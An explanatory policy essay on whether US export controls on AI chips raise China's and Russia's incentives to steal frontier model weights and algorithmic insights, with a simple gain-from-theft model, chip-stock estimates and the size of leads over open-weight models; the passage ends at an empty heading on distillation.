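# Export controls and great-power rivalry as motives for states to steal advanced AI models

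## Chips, model weights and the rules on selling them abroad

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and has cut Russia off from most of its high technology. Over the same years American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built the strongest AI models. They keep those models on their own servers, so customers can send questions and receive answers but cannot buy the models themselves. A government that can buy neither a model nor the chips to build one like it could still steal the model. Export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to listed countries or buyers) might therefore give China and Russia a reason for theft that they would otherwise lack. The strength of that reason depends partly on what a model is and on what the two countries can still get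 lawfully.

### What there is to steal

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called model weights, trillions of them in the largest models. During training, the developer starts with random values, shows the model a vast quantity of text, and adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts the text well. Further rounds of training reward the model for useful answers and solved problems. Anyone who has the file of trained weights and enough chips can then run the model to get answers or work from it, which is called inference.

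Training and inference both use up computing power, the stock of AI chips that a company or state can use, but in very different amounts. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text, and inference at two operations per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Take a model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text. Training it takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. An answer of a thousand tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵, about sixty billion times less. The gap closes for anyone who wants to serve a whole country: after 60 trillion tokens, inference has cost as much as training did. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which shrinks both figures alike.)

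A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, can cost its developer billions of dollars in chips, electricity, salaries and failed experiments, but copying it costs almost nothing. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. The developer still has its own file after a theft, so it may not notice.

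Chips can't be copied the way model weights can. A thief would need a factory to make more of them, and Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, notes that the United States also keeps China from buying the best chipmaking tools, including lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. American controls are therefore strictest on chips, the ingredient of AI that is hardest to steal in useful quantities.

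Developers also have know-how, called algorithmic insights, that the weights only partly reveal. It includes which data to train on and in what proportions, how to keep a training run stable across tens of thousands of chips, and how to set problems that teach a model to reason. Stolen weights give a thief one model that soon becomes outdated, while stolen insights also help with the next model if the thief has the chips to train it. Engineers remember some of these insights and can take them to a new employer without breaking any law.

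Some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. No state needs to steal these open-weight models, so a state has reason to steal a model only if it offers something the open ones don't.

### The chip controls, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued its first broad rule restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Exporters needed a license for any chip that exceeded set limits on both calculation speed and the speed of data transfer to other chips, and BIS would refuse applications by default. BIS also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment at the same time. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, soon offered Chinese buyers the A800 and H800, which stayed within the data transfer limit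 because they exchanged data more slowly than its best products.

A year later BIS dropped the test of connection speed. Since then it has mainly used total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary of the 2023 rules by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to close loopholes and to limit the Chinese government's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which scores about 2,400.

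BIS tightened the rules again before the Biden administration ended. In December 2024, it expanded the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and applied them to more goods that foreign firms make with American technology (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also controlled model weights for the first time.

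BIS limited that control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models with civil and military uses whose developers do not publish the weights. It gave the weights their own entry on the control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, which the trillion-weight model in the example above would have just exceeded. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered some weights that companies produced outside the United States.

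No exporter ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The main compliance date was May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. That month the new head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau as saying that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation. The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

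As of December 2026, no entry on the US control list specifically covers model weights. Someone who sent closed weights to a Chinese military user or a blacklisted company could still break more general rules. But frontier weights stay out of Chinese hands mostly because developers refuse to share them, a refusal backed by criminal laws against trade secret theft and computer intrusion. The loss of 4E091 matters less for theft than it might seem, because thieves would ignore a license requirement anyway.

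The United States tightened its chip rules in 2025 and then loosened them. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license even for the H20, which in effect stopped sales. The administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and were urging companies to avoid it. In December President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's score, in return for a 25 percent share. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the government collects its share through a 25 percent tariff, which the importer pays because the chips enter the United States before going on to China.

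### What Chinese companies may buy, and what they have bought

The formal rule for these sales dates from January 15, 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That covers the H200 and its nearest equivalent from AMD, the MI325X. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

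Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B300, remain off limits. Chinese buyers can still order a product below the H200, the RTX PRO 5500. Nvidia designed it for powerful desktop computers, and it suits inference better than training. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that the three companies, China's largest internet firms, have ordered more than 3 million units. Nvidia has told partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 percent of their orders, with commercial deliveries starting in early 2027.

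The H200 trade has been much smaller than the headlines about its approval suggested. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August the Chinese government let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent. But each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

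That last figure is somewhat doubtful, because it comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in late October, for the H200 and its sister products combined. Even at $20,000 a chip, a low price for an H200, 600,000 of them would cost $12 billion. Much of the stock may have come through resellers or not yet been paid for, or the estimate may be wrong. The smaller claim, that few H200s have lawfully entered the mainland, has better support from Kessler's testimony and the Chinese import limits.

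On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts, without giving a reason, that the company no longer shipped licensed data-center chips of the H200's generation to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The January rule still stands, so Nvidia can still legally sell the H200 there under license.

The Chinese government has done much to keep this trade small. CNA attributes the hold-up in Hong Kong to officials' reluctance to depend more on American technology. It cites press reports that in July officials told companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favor Chinese chips for inference. The companies clearly want more. In late October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about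 $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year before.

Part of China's chip shortage is its government's own choice, since it has turned away chips it could have had. Either the government needs computing power less urgently than Chinese companies do, or it is willing to bear a shortage now to help the domestic industry later. In both cases, US export restrictions alone are not enough to judge how much the government would want a stolen model.

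### Renting chips abroad

For several years Chinese companies had an apparently lawful way around the controls, which was to rent chips in data centers abroad. The 2023 rules barred exporters from shipping advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it was unclear whether that phrase covered a data center in Malaysia that rented out its chips over the internet. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of American AI chips. Miller cites estimates that rented foreign chips supply a fifth of the computing power that Chinese technology companies use for AI, and that the share could have reached a third next year.

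In November 2026, BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips abroad. Under the new rule, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H200s, a very small cluster for frontier training. BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned.

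The rule is clearly worded but may not hold up legally. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it asked Congress for a law to change that, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that the bureau has authority for everything it has done. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers on a large scale have until mid-February 2027 to get licenses, so most of the effect on Chinese computing power is still to come. Evidence about Chinese behavior so far comes from a period when Chinese customers could still rent computing capacity.

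### Russia

The controls on Russia came some months earlier and are broader and simpler. On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS began requiring licenses for nearly all electronics, computers, telecommunications gear, sensors and aerospace equipment bound for Russia, and it would normally refuse them. It applied the same terms to many foreign goods that depend on American technology or software. The European Union, Britain, Japan and other allies adopted similar rules, and later rounds covered ordinary industrial and household goods whose chips could end up in weapons.

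Russia has faced a near-total ban on chip exports for almost five years, and none of the bargaining over China's chips has changed that. Russia belongs to the same arms-embargo group as China, but the January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review only for China and Macau, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for the rest of the group. The new limits on rented chips also apply to Russian companies. The controls on China, by contrast, have changed almost every year, and its government can hope to negotiate looser ones.

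### What the controls are for, and the case against them

The controls have two official purposes, which officials do not always keep separate. The first is to avoid supplying a rival's armed forces with advanced chips, which run intelligence and weapons systems. The second is to stay ahead in AI generally. Miller writes that officials had concluded by 2022 that American power would grow, especially against China, if the United States was home to the leading AI companies and the largest data centers. The January 2026 rule still refers to "technological superiority", even though it loosens the terms. When it closed the rental route, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

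Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, argued for years that they were creating Chinese competitors, because companies that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, Nvidia's main rival in China. He had an obvious commercial interest, but some evidence supports the claim. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Huawei expects its next AI chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and that DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei hardware. The argument is weaker on volume, because by Miller's figure the combined capability of the chips Huawei produces in 2027 will be only 4 percent of Nvidia's. If that is right, the controls leave China short of chips for the next year or two but may create a serious competitor for the 2030s.

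A less familiar objection to export controls on chips is that they encourage theft, because a rival that cannot buy enough chips to train a model has more reason to steal the weights of a finished one. The controls might also make theft less attractive, since a state with few chips can make less use of a model it has stolen.

### State theft, private theft and distillation

Public debate uses the word "theft" for at least three different acts, including state theft and private theft. State theft means taking weights or insights by intrusion or through an insider, for a government or at its direction. In private theft, an employee or a company takes the same things for gain, often by the same methods. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes a similar distinction. A person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for someone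 who does it for commercial advantage. In practice the two kinds of theft can be hard to separate, especially in China, where a startup may depend on state money and the government may benefit from a theft it never ordered.

In distillation, a company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only the access that the developer sells to customers, not the stronger model's weights. The company's model usually picks up some of the stronger model's abilities but not others. The large American developers forbid customers to use outputs to build a competing model, so distillation for that purpose breaks a contract. Whether it also breaks the law is unsettled.

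Treating insider theft, distillation and state theft as one category distorts the evidence. An engineer who copies files to found a company wants money or a career, and would want them with or without chip controls. Distillation gives a laboratory an easier alternative to theft, so widespread distillation could even mean that its government has less need to steal weights. Only state theft bears directly on whether export controls change governments' decisions.

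Export controls cannot fully explain why states would steal AI models. Governments spied on each other's industries and weapons long before AI chips existed, and China and Russia would still have some interest in American models if the United States lifted every restriction. The question is whether the controls, and the rivalry behind them, make theft more attractive to states than it would otherwise be, and by how much.

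## What a stolen model is worth to a state short of chips

Chip controls make a frontier model slower and more expensive to build at home, which raises the value of a stolen one, but they also lower that value by leaving the state fewer chips to run it on. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how many chips the state's intended use requires.

### When theft pays

A government that is considering a theft can set the likely gain against the likely cost. Let p be the chance that the operation succeeds and G the gain if it does. Let c be the cost of the operation, q the chance of attribution (someone establishes who carried out the theft, and for whom) and P the penalty that follows. Theft pays when

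p × G > c + q × P

The state spends c and risks attribution even if it comes away with nothing, so p multiplies only the gain. If the operation has an even chance of success, for example, the model must be worth more than twice the cost and the expected penalty together. Intelligence services probably don't put numbers on all of this, and p, c, q and P depend on security and diplomacy more than on chips. Chip controls act mainly on the gain, which breaks down further:

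G = w × L × min(D, K)

L is the lead, the number of months by which the stolen model is ahead of the best model the thief could otherwise have. D is the number of chips the intended use can absorb, and K is the number available for it. The number of chips at work is min(D, K), the smaller of the two. A team that can use only 20,000 chips gains nothing from having more, and a plan that calls for 500,000 is limited to the chips available. Multiplying L by min(D, K) gives a number of chip-months, where a chip-month is one chip running for one month. The last term, w, is the worth of one chip-month of frontier use, or how much more a chip achieves in a month with the stolen model than with the state's next-best one.

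### A worked example

The numbers in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any country's position. Under loose controls, a country's own models are four months behind the frontier, and it can spare 500,000 chips for a stolen one. Under tight controls, its models are eight months behind, and it can spare 100,000. If w is the same in both cases, the gain rises and falls with the number of chip-months.

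| Use of the stolen model | Chips it can absorb (D) | Chip-months under loose controls (L = 4, K = 500,000) | Chip-months under tight controls (L = 8, K = 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 20,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Break-even use | 200,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| National AI service | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |

A team looking for flaws in software needs only 20,000 chips, which the country has under either regime. Tight controls double the lead from four months to eight, so they double the value of the theft to this team. A service for the whole country could use all 500,000 chips, and tight controls take away four-fifths of them. The longer lead makes up for only part of that loss, so the value of the theft falls by 60 percent. The theft is worth the same under both regimes for a use that needs 200,000 chips, because four months on 200,000 chips and eight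 months on 100,000 both come to 800,000 chip-months.

Controls reduce the value of theft for large uses only if they cut the stock of chips by a larger factor than they lengthen the lead. If tight controls left the country 250,000 chips instead of 100,000, a stolen model would be worth at least as much under tight controls as under loose ones for every use in the table, including the national service.

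A real state would put one stolen model to several uses and give chips to the most valuable first. Suppose it gives the first 20,000 chips to finding flaws and the rest to the national service, and a chip-month spent finding flaws is worth v times one spent on the service. The total gain, counted in chip-months of the service, is 4 × (20,000v + 480,000) under loose controls and 8 × (20,000v + 80,000) under tight ones. The two are equal when v is 16, and above that the gain is larger under tight controls. An intelligence service could easily value a month of work on an enemy's networks at more than sixteen months of drafting office letters, though that ratio would be high for a company.

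### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the stolen model is fully useful for L months and then worthless. A steady decline is more realistic, but it halves the gain in both regimes, so the comparison between them stays the same. A delay before the thief can use the model changes the comparison, because it removes a larger share of the gain when the lead is short. If the advantage declines in a straight line and the thief needs a month to get the model running, the share of the gain that remains is (L − 1)² / L², which is 56 percent for a four-month lead and 77 percent for an eight-month lead. But tight controls might lengthen the delay, because they leave a country more reliant on domestic chips, whose software is less mature.

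Months are also a poor measure of how much better one model is than another. Four months in which developers make a large jump are worth more than eight months of little progress, and w would have to reflect that difference. The value of w probably also varies by use. A better model adds little if the older one already drafts letters well enough, but even a slightly stronger model might find a flaw that the older one always misses.

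Secrecy limits how widely a state can use a stolen model. A government can run one for a few thousand analysts inside a closed facility. It could hardly run one for several hundred million people without engineers and users noticing, and the developer might recognize its own model from the answers. A state that wants to hide the theft is therefore mostly limited to small uses, and for those uses tighter chip controls make theft more valuable.

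Finally, the formula leaves out any value the stolen model still has after the lead has run out. A state could use the model to help train its own next one, or study it to learn something about how its developer built it. Both would add to the gain, but both need chips for training, so chip controls limit these uses more than they limit a small team that only runs the model.

### How many chips each country has

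Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace where the chips went. Since 2022, 72 percent of the computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

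ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates, source by source, that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). The total is higher than Epoch AI's 10 percent would imply, mainly because it includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese-made chips add about 900,000, lawful imports 460,000 and smuggled chips 450,000. Much of this is guesswork, especially the figures for rented and smuggled chips; Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 for smuggling. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million, close to the 2 million that the customs records suggest.

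A single American company uses nearly that many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. With Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, the five leading American developers together used about 6 million. China's companies, government and armed forces have to share a stock less than half that size, even with the rented chips.

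New production will widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* projects that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei is short mainly of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country whose stock of chips doesn't grow soon has a much smaller share of the total.

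China nevertheless has far more chips than any small use of a stolen model would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one recommended setup for running Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model of roughly frontier size (about 1.56 terabytes), uses 64 or more AI chips. Another uses as few as eight of Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is only 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, but four times what the flaw-finding team in the worked example could use.

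Even 20,000 chips may be more than such a team could use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 test report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI let each model read and write up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If a model has a trillion weights and uses two operations per weight per token, 20,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed would process about 3 million tokens a second, enough for about 2,500 attempts a day. The team would probably run out of targets and skilled people to follow up the results before it ran out of chips.

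### Chips for running models and chips for training them

The number of H100-equivalents understates how much inference China can do. Before sales stopped in April 2025, Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are slow at arithmetic but have a lot of fast memory. ChinaTalk counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running a finished model. If each H20 counts as one H100 for that purpose, China has about 3.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.8 million.

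The controls of 2023 to 2025 therefore had the side effect of making American models more valuable to steal. Chinese companies could not buy the chips best suited to training, which lengthened the lead of American models, but they could still buy chips well suited to inference. A stolen model is worth the most to a state that is far behind and has plenty of inference chips. The RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia began offering Chinese buyers in 2026, has the same drawback on a smaller scale. The distinction between training and inference chips isn't clean, because training now includes running models at great length on practice problems, and inference chips help with that too.

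Restrictions on renting chips abroad have a similar effect. A government would be foolish to copy stolen American weights to a rented data center in Malaysia, where the owner or a supplier might find them, so rented chips add little to the K of a stolen model. But they do help Chinese companies train their own models. ChinaTalk doubts that they are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay would hardly affect a run that stays inside one foreign data center. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, had pushed back its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. If that is right, the new American limits on rented chips will lengthen the American lead while barely reducing the chips available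 for a stolen model, which makes them the most likely of all the recent controls to make theft more attractive.

Selling China more chips would make a stolen model more useful for large uses, but less valuable for small ones if Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, found in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that they could do so if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026. Those chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. CFR offers this as a reason to keep the controls, and it may well be right on balance. So few H200s have reached the mainland that neither effect on a stolen model's value has had much chance to appear.

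### How far ahead a stolen model would be

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The increase doesn't mean China slipped in those 29 days, because the count rises daily until a better open model comes out.

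Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, a difference about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months from different evidence, the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

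The gap is wider in cybersecurity. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI had found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most open-weight models of 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. Both agencies matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had recorded. The longer lag in October may mean Chinese developers had not yet matched those jumps.

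All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whereas L depends on the best model the thief could otherwise have. If a Chinese company keeps a stronger model to itself, its government may already be able to use that one, which would make the true lead shorter. The lead could also be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. If open models do better on familiar questions than their general ability warrants, the common indexes understate the gap. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that the gap may reach nine months if developers also make distillation harder.

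The most important correction is for models that American companies have not released. A thief inside a developer's network could take one of these, and a copy taken two months before release would add two months to the lead. It is hard for outsiders to judge how far ahead the internal models are. In late 2026 OpenAI published a chart of one measure of its progress, how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-6.2 did far better than GPT-5.2 on this measure, and that an unreleased successor did better still. The measure leaves out everything developers do after that first stage, which Mowshowitz considers at least half the picture. The chart is still a good reason to treat three months as the low end of the lead for a thief who could choose which model to take.

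These lags are short considering how few chips China has. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, gives two growth rates that allow a rough check. Better methods have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and frontier developers have been increasing the computing power of their training runs about fivefold a year, for a combined fifteenfold gain. A country that matches that growth and uses the same methods, but always has a seventh of the computing power, should reach each level of performance ln 7 / ln 15 of a year later, or almost nine months. Chinese companies do better than that. They learn from American work in ways that don't require theft, and American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers.

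The worked example set the lead and the stock of chips independently, but the same arithmetic links them. Halving a country's chips should add ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or about three months, to its lag, so a lag of five months would become eight. A stolen model would then be worth 60 percent more for a small use and 20 percent less for a use that would occupy every chip. For the fivefold cut in the worked example, the lag would grow by about seven months instead of four, and the break-even point would move from 200,000 chips to about 275,000. These estimates are rough, because past growth rates may not hold and national stocks are only a rough measure of what any one developer can use. But they suggest that the example, if anything, understates how much tight controls add to the value of a stolen model.

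### What it would cost to build the model instead

A state that steals a model also avoids the cost of developing one. According to Epoch AI's study of chip users, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025 it split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. If it does the same in 2026, research will use about $25 billion worth. Epoch AI also estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A state that steals the finished weights gets a model shaped by those experiments without paying for any of them, including the ones that failed.

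A company that follows the leader can spend much less because it already knows that such a model can be built and roughly how. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million and its capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek-V3 came out at the end of 2024, and matching a frontier model of late 2026 would surely cost more. Still, a follower can build an equivalent model for much less than the leader spent, so OpenAI's budget overstates what a Chinese thief would save.

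The theft saves the state either money or time, and adding the two would count the same benefit twice. If the state would otherwise have started building an equal model on the day of the theft, it saves the cost of building. If it would have waited for its companies to catch up, it gains the use of the model for the months in between. Apart from the time saved, a stolen model is worth roughly no more than the cost of building one to a state that can buy all the chips it wants. Chip controls remove that limit, because a state that cannot buy a million advanced chips cannot build the model on schedule, however much it is willing to spend.

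The evidence on how badly China wants more computing power is mixed. H200 server prices have tripled on the mainland's unofficial market, which suggests that Chinese companies place a high value on an extra month's use of a chip. Yet their government has held back H200 imports. If it thought a few more months of frontier AI across the economy were more important than almost anything else, it would have let those chips in. It probably does not see an urgent need to run a stolen model as a large national service. This evidence has little bearing on intelligence or military uses, which need few chips and would get them first.

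A lack of money also holds Chinese developers back. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips, they would struggle to afford as many as their American rivals, and American models would probably keep some of their lead. So part of the gain from stealing a model would remain without export controls.

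### Why the weights lose value within months

A stolen model loses value as freely available models catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on November 4, matched the overall score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. If a state had stolen Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, it would have had 64 days with a model stronger than any it could download. After that, it could have downloaded one about as good for free, without risking a diplomatic crisis. Fable 5.1 might still have been better at particular tasks, since an overall score hides such differences, but most of its lead was gone.

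The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time. It halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to figures in the RAND study. At that rate, a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with half as many eight months later and an eighth as many after two years. A country with few chips may therefore be unable to match a model in the year it appears but able to do so two years later.

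In cybersecurity, a stolen model can also lose its usefulness because defenders have access to newer ones. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as a window in which defenders can prepare before everyone has the same abilities. They can use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws in their own software. By the time a thief has its copy running, defenders will have fixed some of the flaws it could have found, even if no domestic rival has matched the model. The thief therefore has reason to use the model quickly and intensively, and a state might briefly want many more chips than if it spread the work over a year.

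To stay at the frontier by theft alone, a state would have to steal repeatedly. With a lead of four months, it would need a new model three times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each theft had a one-in-ten chance of being attributed. Over two years and six thefts, the chance of at least one attribution would be 47 percent. A longer lead would also help the thief here. With a lead of eight months, the state would need only three thefts in two years, and the chance would fall to 27 percent. Developers would probably tighten their security after the first theft they noticed, making the next one harder.

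### What the weights do not contain

Repeated theft matters more because a stolen model mostly doesn't teach its new owner how to build the next one. An expert can learn something about a model's design from its weights, but not which training data the developer threw away or which experiments failed. A thief that wants to build a successor must work these things out or steal them separately.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide this know-how, the algorithmic insights, by the stage at which developers use it. Some insights concern the main training run, such as how to design the model and select data. Others concern the cheaper training that follows, which can add a great deal to what a model can do. The rest make a finished model run faster or give better answers. A thief with only the weights would benefit from the first two groups, because their effects are built into the weights, but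 could not reproduce those effects itself. It may lack the last group altogether, because many of those insights are in the software that surrounds the model. Without them, the thief would get less work out of each chip, a serious loss for a country short of chips.

The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers published the idea in 2017. A rival that stole it before then would have had no model to use the next day, but could have made every language model it trained afterward more useful. The study concludes that some insights are in certain respects worth more than any single model.

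Some insights also stay useful longer than a stolen model. A method that other researchers rediscover within weeks is hardly worth stealing, but one that stays secret for years can improve several generations of models, and it may work on Huawei's chips as well as on Nvidia's. Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The basic idea of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is simple enough to explain in a conversation.

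Chip controls affect the value of stolen insights in two ways, as they do for weights. A shortage of chips lowers the value of a new training method, which is of little use to a state without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. But many insights let a developer do more with the same chips. If a method does the same training with a third of the computing power, a developer with 100,000 chips can do what used to take 300,000. A company in California could buy more chips instead, so the method is worth at most what those chips would cost it. The method can be worth more to a Chinese company that can't buy them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, whose models of late 2024 and early 2025 came close to leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, partly thanks to better methods.

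China has enough chips and engineers to make good use of stolen methods, but unlike the richest American companies, it can't test every promising idea at full scale. Its developers would save the most by learning the results of expensive experiments, including the failures. A state with almost no AI industry would find a finished model much more useful than those results, because it could run the model on a few dozen chips.

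## Distillation, smuggling and the other routes to the same capability

In the formula for the gain from theft, the lead is the gap between a stolen model and the best one the thief could otherwise have. Every other route to the same capability therefore reduces the value of theft. If distillation and smuggled chips have already brought a country from eight months behind the frontier to four, a stolen model gives it half as many months of advantage. Smuggling can also add to the value of theft, because the chips could run a stolen model. Distillation brings in no chips, so it mostly shortens the lead.

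### How distillation works

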